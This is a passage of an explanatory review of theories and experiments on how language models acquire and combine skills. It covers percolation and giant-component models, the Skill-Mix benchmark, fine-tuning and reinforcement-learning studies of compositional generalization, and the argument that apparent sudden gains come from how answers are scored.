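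The theory also covers specialized skills that require basic ones, as when a developer trains a general model further on legal texts. Lacking a small share of the basic skills can greatly limit what the learner gains from specialized texts. In one example, each specialized skill requires three basic skills on average, and each specialized text requires three specialized skills. If the learner lacks 10% of the basic skills, it cannot acquire about 26% of the specialized skills. About 54% of the specialized texts require at least one of those, and the theory assumes that the learner gains nothing from such texts.

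### The best model size for a given budget

Researchers usually discuss emergence in terms of model size, which a threshold in texts per skill leaves out. Nayak and Varshney include model size by separating concepts from skills. A model learns concepts from texts, one unknown concept at a time, and acquires skills from the concepts. As with Michaud and colleagues' quanta, each concept takes up a fixed number of parameters.

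With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model is trained on less text. A model that is too small learns all the concepts it has room for, but it has room for few. If the model is too large, it has too few texts per concept, falls below the threshold and learns almost nothing. The best model is close to the threshold, where the number of texts per concept is about the same for any large budget. Nayak and Varshney prove that parameters and data should therefore grow in equal proportion, so with a hundred times the computation, both should be ten times larger.

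Hoffmann and colleagues had found the same rule by experiment. Matching their numbers is less impressive, because the match depends on constants that the theory doesn't determine. Nayak and Varshney assume 200,000 parameters per concept, 800,000 tokens per text and six concepts per text. With these values, the recursion gives a threshold of about 4.5 texts per concept, or 18 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20. But 800,000 tokens is longer than most books, and a different text length would give a different ratio.

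Equal growth of data and model size also depends on all concepts being equally common. If concept frequencies follow a power law, data should grow faster than model size, as training steps do in Nam and colleagues' version of the quantization model.

### When skills form a giant component

To study which learned skills a model can combine, Liao, Chang and Hong link two learned skills if they appear in the same text. They then look for a giant component, a single connected cluster that contains a fixed share of all skills. With five skills per text, the giant component appears at the same threshold at which the model learns the skills. With an average of one skill per text, the model learns skills gradually, but they don't form a giant component until there are about 1.5 texts per skill.

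Nayak and Varshney require more evidence to link two skills. Enough different pairs of the skills' concepts must appear together in the training texts, and the model must have acquired the prerequisites of both skills. In their numerical example, the required number of pairs rises from about one for the most basic skills to about 1,100 for the most advanced.

They treat the result as a random graph. Let c be the average number of links per skill, and γ the share of skills in the giant component. A skill is outside the component if none of its links leads there. It has c links on average, and each leads to the component with probability γ, so the chance that none does is e^(−cγ). This gives

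γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

If c is at most 1, the only solution is γ = 0. Above 1 there is a positive solution as well, which gives the size of the giant component. Nayak and Varshney assume that a model can combine any skills connected by a path. If a task needs m randomly chosen skills, the chance that all of them are in the giant component is γ^m, so the model can combine them with at least that probability:

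| Links per skill, c | Share in giant component, γ | 2 skills | 4 skills | 8 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The giant component grows from zero without a jump. At c = 1.1 it contains 18% of the skills, and the value for four skills is 0.1%. The much steeper rise in Nayak and Varshney's curves comes from c, which rises sharply with model size once typical pairs of skills reach the required number of shared appearances.

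### Plateaus

Skills in this theory have levels, and each skill above the lowest level requires several from the level below. A giant component can therefore form at one level only after giant components have formed at the levels below. If a task needs skills from a single level, accuracy rises in one step as the model grows. A benchmark usually mixes tasks of different levels, so its accuracy is an average of many such steps.

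The shape of that average depends on how the levels are distributed. If they cluster around one value, the steps merge into a smooth rise. If they form separate groups, accuracy rises, plateaus and rises again. Nayak and Varshney give an example with 100 levels, in which 40% of tasks are centered on level 20, 40% on level 60 and 20% on level 95. The guaranteed accuracy plateaus near 40% and again near 80% before the last group of tasks becomes possible.

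They conclude that a plateau may be a sign of further gains. It may also mean that the remaining questions are faulty, or that they require something the model can't learn from text. One can't use the theory to tell these cases apart without an independent measure of each task's level, because one could fit almost any rising curve by choosing the levels freely.

### Does a path between two skills mean that a model can combine them?

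Nayak and Varshney's results on combinations depend on a rule they assume rather than derive. The rule is that the model can combine skill 1 with skill 3 if the training data contain enough texts combining skill 1 with skill 2 and enough combining skill 2 with skill 3. Applying the rule repeatedly extends it to skills connected by a path of any length.

Most of the skill combinations the theory predicts depend on the assumption that a model can combine any two skills connected by a path of links. For example, 1,000 skills with an average of two links each form about 1,000 linked pairs, or 0.2% of all possible pairs, yet under the theory the model can handle at least 63% of pairs. The typical path between two skills in the giant component has around ten links. Even if each step along a path succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten steps would succeed only 35% of the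 time.

The rule is also doubtful when a single intermediate skill links two others. Texts that combine chess with French, and others that combine French with cookery, don't obviously prepare a model for a text that needs both chess and cookery. Texts about chess in French may help it use French in a new setting, but relating chess to cookery is a different ability. A path might still be evidence that two skills belong to the same broad field. Whether it is enough depends on what the links mean, which researchers can control in an artificial language.

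### A percolation experiment on transformers

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested a related threshold on small transformers. They invented a language with a fixed grammar, whose 900 entities and 18,000 properties are divided evenly among ten classes. A class is like the category "humans", whose members can be tall or stoic but can't ring. Any entity can have any property of its class, but the training sentences pair each entity with only 15% of those properties, or about 270.

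In 80% of the training examples, the model had to write a valid sentence of its own. In the rest, it had to unscramble a sentence or write one containing given words. It saw new sentences at every step.

The model learned in three phases:

1. After about 100 training steps, it began to produce grammatical sentences.
2. At around 1,000 steps, it learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs, and its score on this test rose from almost zero to nearly perfect. Soon afterwards it improved suddenly at ordering scrambled sentences and at using given words.
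3. Its score for matching entities with descriptive properties stayed slightly above 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. At around 10,000 steps it began to climb, eventually reaching 30–35%.

Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorizing pairs could have raised the third-phase score to at most 20%, so the model must have been accepting valid pairs it had never seen. They use "emergence" only for cases like this, in which several tasks improve together because the model has learned a structure the tasks share.

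They explain the third phase with percolation, the random formation of clusters that Brill used to derive power laws. Here the nodes are entities and properties, and each pair seen in training adds a link. Large clusters should appear once the number of linked pairs reaches about

√(number of entities × number of properties)

or roughly 4,000 out of 16 million conceivable pairs. The model could then infer from a chain of links that an entity and a property belong to the same class. In this language the inference is always correct, because links never cross from one class to another and everything within a class goes together. Nayak and Varshney's skill graph has no such guarantee. Even here, the match with percolation is exact only if the model can follow chains of unlimited length.

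The theory predicts that the number of training steps before the third phase starts is proportional to the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the start by a factor of 1.6. When they divided the training steps by the square root of the number of properties, the points at which the descriptive scores began to climb roughly coincided. As expected, scores for verbs didn't depend on the number of descriptive properties.

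The theory was less accurate for the task of ordering scrambled descriptive sentences. The point at which this ability appeared grew as the 1.5 power of the number of properties, or about 4.2 times over the same range. With 1,800 entities instead of 900, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues cannot explain this, but they suspect that the model also has to learn a procedure for ordering words, which interacts with the rest of the language. The theory thus predicted when the model would learn the classes, but not when it could use them in a more complex task.

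Even the successful prediction covers only how the threshold moves, not where it lies. Each step supplied about 32 descriptive sentences, so the model had seen 4,000 pairs after roughly 130 steps, long before the change at around step 10,000. Perhaps the model has to see a pair several times to learn it. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four sightings in their estimate for memorization, which would move the threshold to about 7,000 steps. But the delay would then grow roughly as the 0.85 power of the number of properties instead of the square root. The experiment is good evidence that learning a shared structure can bring on several abilities at once, but weaker evidence that the percolation threshold is the cause.

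### Reasoning as a walk over skills

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, extend these graphs to models that reason in writing before they answer. In their theory, called directed stochastic skill search, a task requires m skills in a certain order. At each step, the model has probability s of both choosing the right skill and applying it successfully. A failed step takes time but doesn't undo earlier progress. With m = 4 and s = 0.5, the model has a 6% chance of finishing within four steps, 64% within eight and 93% within twelve.

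These figures assume that the model can combine the four skills. If it can do so only with probability γ^4, the theory multiplies the chance of success by that factor. At γ = 0.8, even unlimited reasoning then can't raise the chance of success above about 40%, unless the model can break the task down into simpler skills from a lower level.

Longer reasoning can also make an ability appear at a smaller model size. Suppose a larger model raises the chance of success per step from 5% to 10% on a task that needs one skill. Over ten steps, the chance of succeeding at least once rises from 40% to 65%, a gain of 25 percentage points instead of five. This calculation assumes that errors are harmless, but He and colleagues found that accumulating errors limited their model on long sequences.

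The 2025 theory also no longer requires two skills to appear together in training to be linked. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that the earlier rule sometimes predicted better performance when a model's ratio of data to parameters moved away from the optimum, contrary to what researchers observe. Under the new rule, two skills are linked whenever the model has acquired both skills and their prerequisites.

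Ellis-Mohr and colleagues continue to use the formula for a random graph with independent links, but the new rule doesn't produce independent links. If the model has acquired 100 of 1,000 basic skills, the rule links those 100 to one another and leaves the other 900 without any links, so the connected cluster should contain 10% of the skills. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues would instead give each pair a 1% chance of a link, which means about ten links per skill and a giant component containing nearly all 1,000. Under the new rule, combinations appear only as fast as the model acquires the basic skills, so the giant component no longer provides a reason for them to appear suddenly.

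## Can language models combine skills they have not seen together?

In several experiments, language models combined skills they had not practiced together. But in most of these experiments, the models had first practiced other combinations, and their accuracy fell quickly as tasks required more skills.

### A writing test with random skills

The first direct test came from a team that included Arora and Goyal. Their benchmark, *Skill-Mix*, has 101 language skills, such as metaphor, spatial reasoning and the red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so a model has very likely met it in training. Each question combines one topic with k skills, all chosen at random. The model gets a definition and an example of each skill and has to write a passage of at most k − 1 sentences that illustrates all of them. (Here k is both the number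 of skills in a text and the size of the composite skill.)

One question asked for three sentences on dueling that showed a metaphor, everyday physics, a self-serving bias and a statistical syllogism, which applies a rule that is usually true to a particular case. The speaker in GPT-4's passage calls the duel a "dance with steel" and considers victory as certain as the fall of an object. He argues that he must be nimble because most duelists of his reputation are, and that only uneven ground could defeat him. The passage had four sentences instead of three, which GPT-4 corrected when asked to recheck it. The researchers took the test themselves and needed over seven minutes per question at this level.

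GPT-4 also graded the passages. A passage earned one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. A model had three tries at each of 100 combinations, and its score was the share of combinations for which at least one try earned every point. A score of 0.29 therefore means that between 10% and 29% of tries succeeded. In a stricter version, the researchers gave no credit for a skill that the passage named and left out combinations with any of 17 common skills.

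| Model | Version | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | standard | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | strict | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | standard | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | standard | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | standard | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.02 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | standard | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

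Full marks become rarer as the number of requested skills (k) increases, partly because there are more chances to miss one. At k = 6, GPT-4's best passages still illustrated 84% of the requested skills on average.

The scores also depend on the grader. When the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model graded its own answers, it scored 0.47 at k = 3 instead of 0.02. The researchers found GPT-4 more reliable in spot checks. Five human graders disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average, so small differences between models mean little. The models tested also date from 2023, so their scores don't indicate the limits of the best models of 2026.

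### Were GPT-4's combinations new?

If a model's training data already contained passages with the same skills and topic, a good score does not show that the model can make new combinations. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so the researchers estimated how common such passages are in RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. They had GPT-4 check a sample of three-sentence passages and, with the 17 common skills removed, estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%. RedPajama has at most 50 billion sentences, so a passage could start in at most about 50 billion places.

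If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages with a given topic and five given skills is at most

0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × (5 × 10^10) ≈ 0.07

Therefore, no more than about 7% of the combinations can appear in the collection, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of them. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the collection, about two-fifths of its successes must have been on new combinations. *Skill-Mix* gives a more cautious estimate of over a third. At k = 6, the expected number of passages drops to 0.001 and GPT-4's score drops to 0.08, so nearly all of its successes should have been on new combinations.

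The five-skill result has very little margin for error. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills. If related skills cluster in real text, so that matching passages are 1.8 times as common as the calculation assumes, the calculation no longer guarantees any new combinations. More training data would have the same effect. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) estimate that 11% of combinations appear in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, and note that GPT-4 may have trained on more.

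The six-skill result would hold even with about 80 times as many matches as assumed, but passage length may account for much of that margin. The frequencies come from three-sentence passages, while a six-skill answer could have five sentences. If each skill and the topic are 5/3 times as common in the longer passages, there are about 36 times as many matches. The score of 0.08 also probably represents only two or three successes, because only about a third of random six-skill combinations avoid all 17 common skills.

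On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a model can reproduce any passage that occurs even once in its training data, which greatly overestimates how much models memorize. GPT-4 probably produced new combinations of skills, but the calculation does not prove it.

### Does the doubling rule fit?

The three LLaMA-2 models share training data and methods, so they can be compared by size. Scores dropped off at k = 2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and at k = 3 for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. *Skill-Mix* presents this as agreeing with Arora and Goyal's theory, because the larger models could combine more skills.

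The theory's doubling rule, however, requires parameters and data to both grow tenfold, and here only the parameters grew. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters with LLaMA-2's 2 trillion training tokens cuts the excess loss by about 30%. The number of skills a model can combine should then grow by a factor of about 1.4, from two to roughly three. The results fit that prediction, but they would fit almost any prediction of slow improvement. At k = 3, the 13-billion-parameter model succeeded five times in 100 and the 70-billion one only twice.

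Even a closer fit would be weak evidence for the theory, which covers only the understanding of ordinary texts. The benchmark tests whether a model can write a passage that uses a given list of skills and that hardly anyone would write otherwise. A model might understand a text that uses five skills without being able to write one, so a low score doesn't contradict the theory.

A high score doesn't confirm it either, because training after pretraining can raise the score greatly. Xwin-LM-70B, which is based on LLaMA-2, scored 0.22 at k = 3, compared with 0.02 for LLaMA-2's own 70-billion-parameter chat model. Some of Xwin's answers suggested that it had been trained on responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

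### Learning to combine from examples

Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether examples can teach a model to combine skills. They had GPT-4 write passages for the benchmark and kept 13,957 that earned full marks, each illustrating one, two or three skills. They then used these passages to fine-tune two smaller models, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialized dataset.)

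The passages with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The 48 held-out skills, from areas such as logic, common sense and theory of mind, appeared only in passages with a single skill. The fine-tuned models therefore knew the held-out skills but had not practiced combining them. On held-out skills and new topics, they earned full marks on these shares of combinations:

| Model | Skills per training passage | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
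|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | no fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-2 | one | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-2 | one or two | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-2 | one to three | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Mistral | no fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mistral | one | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral | one or two | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Mistral | one to three | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

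The single-skill rows show that the gains came mostly from practice at combining skills. Training on single skills raised LLaMA-2's score on one held-out skill from 0.46 to 0.87 but barely changed its score on combinations of three. Training on pairs and triples also helped with sets of four and five, which were not in the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general "meta-skill" of combining skills. This goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which limits combinations to the number of skills in a training text.

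Combining skills was still harder than using them one at a time. After the most extensive training, LLaMA-2 scored 0.96 on single held-out skills. If combining them added no difficulty, it should have managed three together about 88% of the time, but it did so only 37% of the time.

Passages with more skills were also better training material. On sets of four skills drawn from all the skills, LLaMA-2 scored 0.11 after training on 8,000 passages, about 2,000 of which had three skills, and 0.01 after training on some 10,000 passages with only one or two.

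GPT-4 wrote the training passages and graded the results, so its grades might have been biased toward its own style. To check this, the researchers regraded some of the answers with Claude 3 Opus, and the scores were higher overall but showed the same pattern. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

The fine-tuned models failed the novelty test that GPT-4 had narrowly passed. With common skills removed, they scored 0.02 to 0.03 on five held-out skills, short of the 0.11 needed. Adding about 1,000 passages with four skills raised LLaMA-2's score to 0.05 and did not help Mistral. Their successes might still have been new, but the calculation can't establish that.

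Berthon and colleagues used digit tasks, which make it easier to tell which combinations a model has practiced. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on operations such as sorting digits or adding 1 to each, and withheld a quarter of the three-operation combinations. On strings of two to four digits, the model got 96–97% of the withheld combinations right. On nine-digit strings, which were longer than any in training, it got 58% of the withheld combinations right, compared with 74% for combinations it had practiced.

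The researchers also added new operations as trainable vocabulary items, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One replaced each odd digit with 0 and each even digit with 1. After training on this operation only by itself, the model combined it correctly with an unfamiliar partner 36% of the time. This rose to 60% when training included pairs and 85% when it included triples, with the same number of examples in each case. As in the writing test, a skill was easier to recombine if the model had learned it in combination with others.

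Berthon and colleagues then tried the method on the writing benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a separate vocabulary item for each of two logical skills, keeping each skill out of the other's training examples. With both items in the prompt, the model usually used the two skills together, according to GPT-5's grading. This is a good result for a small model, but the test covered only one pair of skills and 50 questions.

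Results on more ordinary requests are less clear. Wei and colleagues added 500 examples that combined two skills to 4,000 single-skill instructions. The trained model's score on WildBench, a test of complex user requests, rose from −22.75 to 23.91. They call this a compositional threshold. But the combined examples may also have taught the model to write better answers generally, and WildBench doesn't separately measure the ability to combine skills.

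The full method, which selects related skills for each example, brought little or no benefit to models that could already follow instructions. Qwen's score rose from 45.4 to 45.7 and Mistral's from 28.6 to 29.0, while Llama gained about two points. Training on random pairs of skills made all three models worse, so much of the method's advantage over random pairing came from avoiding that damage.

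### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

Fine-tuning on examples gives a model finished solutions to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Skeptics argue that reinforcement learning only brings out answers the model could already have found with enough tries. Researchers can test that view by teaching a model individual skills first and then checking whether it learns to combine them.

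Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions that alter a string of characters, for instance by removing its vowels. They gave the functions meaningless names and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to apply each one from its name alone. In a second stage, they trained the model on one group of functions and tested it on combinations of functions from the other group, which it had learned to apply individually but had not been trained to combine.

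Both the training method and practice on combinations affected accuracy on combined functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on triples. Reinforcement learning on pairs brought accuracy to 64% on new pairs, about 30% on triples and 15% on sets of four. Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own correct solutions, used the same practice pairs but reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples.

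On hard problems that combined five functions, the model trained with reinforcement learning led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one try and by about 25 with 1,024 tries. If training had merely made existing answers more reliable, the lead should have shrunk with more tries. On problems that combined three functions, the other models' mistakes were mostly ignoring part of the problem or misreading the order of the functions. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the most common mistake was applying a single function wrongly.

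Some of this ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine given numbers into a formula that equals a target. For a model that had learned the basics of Countdown, practice with string pairs raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35%, but accuracy on four-number puzzles reached only about 6%. A model that had not learned the basics failed completely, so learning to combine skills did not make up for lacking the basic skills themselves.

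*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model whose pretraining data the researchers fully controlled. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new combinations that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more tries. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved early and then stopped improving.

*Composition-RL* (2026) also provides evidence, using ordinary mathematics problems. It describes training models on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Unlike the string functions, these problems may resemble ones in the pretraining data, so it is harder to tell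 what was new to the models.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reached a different conclusion. The experiment used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with the numbers' names shuffled and results wrapping around at 11. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned from worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to practice chains of three to five problems. It improved substantially on these chains if the worked examples had included chains of two, but did not improve at all if they had included only separate problems, even though it had the necessary skills.

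In the second case, the model may have succeeded too rarely for reinforcement learning to have anything to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on pairs, which it sometimes solved from the start, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to chains of three or more. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised practice with combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. The two stages together used half as much training as the attempt with reinforcement learning alone.

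Krishnamurthy and colleagues also gave the model single problems that it could solve by working either forward or backward. When the worked examples included both methods, reinforcement learning taught the model to choose the right one, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. When the examples included only one method, the model never learned the other.

### Where models fail to combine

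Yuan and colleagues' string problems specify which functions to apply and in what order, but in real-world problems the solver often has to work that out. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this harder kind of combination in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often brought accuracy above 69% on each, but in almost all cases the model still failed on problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to training without combinations, which gives the model no reason to learn how to combine skills. He and colleagues likewise recommend training on whole multi-step tasks instead of isolated drills.

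However, models do not always need to practice combining skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning on several families of programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve 60–70% of problems in some new combinations of those families, up from almost none. For instance, it could write a simulation with both a moving box and gravity. The researchers suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can merge separate modules without inventing a new line of reasoning. The model still scored close to zero on problems that required a qualitatively different solution.

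Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied a task in which the model must discover which operations to combine. It sees examples of colored grids before and after a transformation and must write a program that produces the change, drawing on 119 basic operations. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts worked. When the model had first been trained only on single operations, reinforcement learning produced no successful combinations.

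Their worked examples helped only if they really required two operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for example, gives the same result as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can solve that problem with a single operation and get no practice at combining two. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of new two-operation problems when the researchers removed problems with such shortcuts from its training data, but under 1% when the training programs had shortcuts.

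Even good examples helped mainly with problems of the same length. Adding 500 three-operation examples raised success on three-operation problems from 1.0% to 10.6%, but on four-operation problems only from 1.4% to 2.4%. Reinforcement learning added 2.1 percentage points on two-operation problems with 64 attempts, but produced no measurable gain with 256 or more. These results support the skeptics and conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. Differences between the tasks may partly explain the conflict. A model that has learned to carry out stated steps in order can apply the same routine to a longer list, but finding the right steps gets much harder as the number of possible programs grows.

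How skills fit together also matters, though Arora and Goyal's theory leaves this out. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown with reinforcement learning and analyzed the structure of their formulas. The models generalized to puzzles with more numbers and to formulas with new structures. They mastered balanced formulas such as (a + b) × (c − d), which split into two separate calculations, before deeply nested ones. Formulas with the nesting on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), remained unreliable, more so than others of the same depth.

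## When do the theories predict a sudden gain in a composite skill?

Extended to composite skills, the quantization model predicts that a network acquires each composite suddenly, but that average performance over many composites usually rises smoothly. Arora and Goyal's theorem guarantees a minimum level of competence on combinations of skills, and this minimum rises gradually. Only the giant-component models have a threshold for combining skills in general. Strict scoring or chance in a single training run can also produce a jump, so a jump alone is weak evidence for any of these theories.

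### Tasks that need several quanta at once

In the original quantization model, the gains from different quanta add up, so no task needs several at once. The simplest extension adds tasks that a network gets right only if it has learned all m of the relevant quanta. Because the network learns quanta from most to least frequent, it acquires such a task when it learns the rarest of them. Suppose a task needs the quanta ranked 3, 8, 20, 45 and 700. A network that has learned the first 45 quanta has four of the five it needs, and it keeps failing the task until it learns the 700th.

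The average behaves differently. Suppose a test designer draws the m quanta for each task independently, according to their use frequency. If the network has the right quantum for a share F of single draws, it can do a share F^m of the composites. With α = 0.5, the frequency formula of Michaud and colleagues gives these shares:

| Quanta learned | Single draws | Five at once | Ten at once |
|---|---|---|---|
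| 10 | 76% | 26% | 7% |
| 100 | 92% | 67% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 88% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 96% | 93% |

This model predicts no sudden gain. Once F is close to 1, the failure rate on composites is about m times the failure rate on single draws, so it falls with the same exponent, α. For a network to fail on sets of m skills no more often than it used to fail on single skills, its failure rate on single skills has to fall by a factor of m. Arora and Goyal's doubling rule gives the same relation, but here it follows without a random graph. With α = 0.5, sets of five take 25 times as many quanta as single skills to reach a given failure rate. With the exponent of 0.083 measured on Pythia, they would take about 260 million times as many.

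However, benchmarks rarely draw skills by frequency. *Skill-Mix*, for example, is equally likely to pick any skill on its list. If such a list consisted of the 1,000 most used quanta, a network with n of them could do (n/1,000)^5 of the tasks that need five quanta. It could do 3% of them with 500 quanta, 33% with 800, 59% with 900 and 100% with 1,000, so nearly all of the gain comes in one doubling of the number of quanta. The gain would be even sharper if all the tasks shared one rare quantum, as in an addition test where every sum involves carrying. A benchmark can therefore show a sudden gain because its designers happened to choose tasks with the same bottleneck.

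This extension assumes that combining skills takes no skill of its own. The fine-tuning experiments on *Skill-Mix* suggest otherwise, since practice on pairs of skills improved combinations of three, but practice on single skills barely helped. One could treat the ability to combine as another quantum. If it ranked 100th and α were 0.5, the network would jump from performing none of the fivefold tasks to performing 67% of them as soon as it learned this quantum. But the theory doesn't predict where the quantum would rank.

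### Gradual minimums and real thresholds

In the random-graph theorem, the limits on error rates tighten gradually as θ falls, which fits the term "slow emergence". Arora and Goyal also observe that performance on many tasks improves together as models grow, often soonest on tasks whose text resembles the training text. The theorem can explain why tasks improve together, because one θ governs all the skills, but not why some improve sooner.

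The guaranteed minimum also doesn't rule out a sudden gain. The theorem excludes a fraction of the skill sets, and a model could fail completely at one of those until it reaches a certain size, then master it at once. Even on a set the theorem covers, performance can jump from the minimum to a much higher level. A sudden gain in one composite skill is therefore consistent with the theorem, which also gets little support from a gradual gain.

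Nayak and Varshney's model has a threshold at an average of one link per skill. Many composite skills should therefore become possible at about the same model size, including some whose component skills never appeared together in training. A benchmark that mixes tasks of different levels averages over many such thresholds, so its score can still rise gradually.

### What a forecaster would need to know

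*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a useful toy model of emergence should predict a curve and not merely offer an analogy. For a particular composite skill, a forecast would require the following information:

| Theory | One given composite | Average over many | Information needed for one composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model, extended | sudden, when the network learns the rarest part | smooth if tasks use skills by frequency | its parts, the frequency of the rarest, and the examples or parameters per quantum |
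| Random-graph theorem | no prediction | minimum rises gradually | no amount is enough |
| Giant component | sudden, when its last skill joins the component | sharp for one level, smooth for a mixture | its level and prerequisites, and how often skills must appear together to form a link |

The quantization model makes the most definite forecast. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a quantum, and one token in ten million uses the rarest part of a composite skill, the network should gain that skill after about 10 billion tokens. If the estimate of that frequency is off by a factor of two, so is the forecast. Nam and colleagues made this kind of forecast successfully for parity puzzles, where they knew the parts. For ordinary text, the hard step is identifying the parts.

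The theorem guarantees that a model does well on most sets of skills but doesn't identify which ones. So even someone who knew θ and k exactly couldn't use it to tell whether a model can combine irony with division.

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) describes small networks that learned to combine relations according to 16 different laws. In the shallowest networks, the median time before a network reliably answered all new questions about a law ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data, depending on the law. A calculation from each network's initial weights predicted these times with a median error of zero. With complete information, a sudden gain can therefore sometimes be predicted, but nobody knows the skills of a language model in comparable detail.

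### Sudden gains that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Take an addition problem with a five-digit answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5 and gets 5 × (1 − p) digits wrong on average. Suppose that scaling repeatedly halves the loss per digit:

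| Loss per digit, nats | Each digit right | Whole answer right | Wrong digits on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.35 | 71% | 18% | 1.5 |
| 0.17 | 84% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 0.09 | 92% | 65% | 0.4 |

The model improves steadily, yet its share of correct answers rises more than twentyfold. The rise looks even more abrupt on a small test. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time solves one problem in 3,125, so it will usually score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

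Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

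Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tests. Over 92% of the cases labeled emergent by hand used one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with a score based on the probabilities of the answers. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

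This is strong evidence that scoring explains many of the published jumps, but it doesn't show that models always improve smoothly. The largest GPT-3 model had 26 times the parameters of the next, so a real jump could lie between them. The 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those two rules. Harsh scoring is sometimes appropriate, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Arora and Goyal's measure of competence is also harsh, since it counts a text as a mistake once the total loss on its questions reaches a fixed limit.

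The formula p^5 has the same form as (n/1,000)^5, the formula for five skills drawn with equal chances from a list. So we can't tell from an accuracy curve whether a model is getting a little better at every digit or mastering separate skills one at a time.

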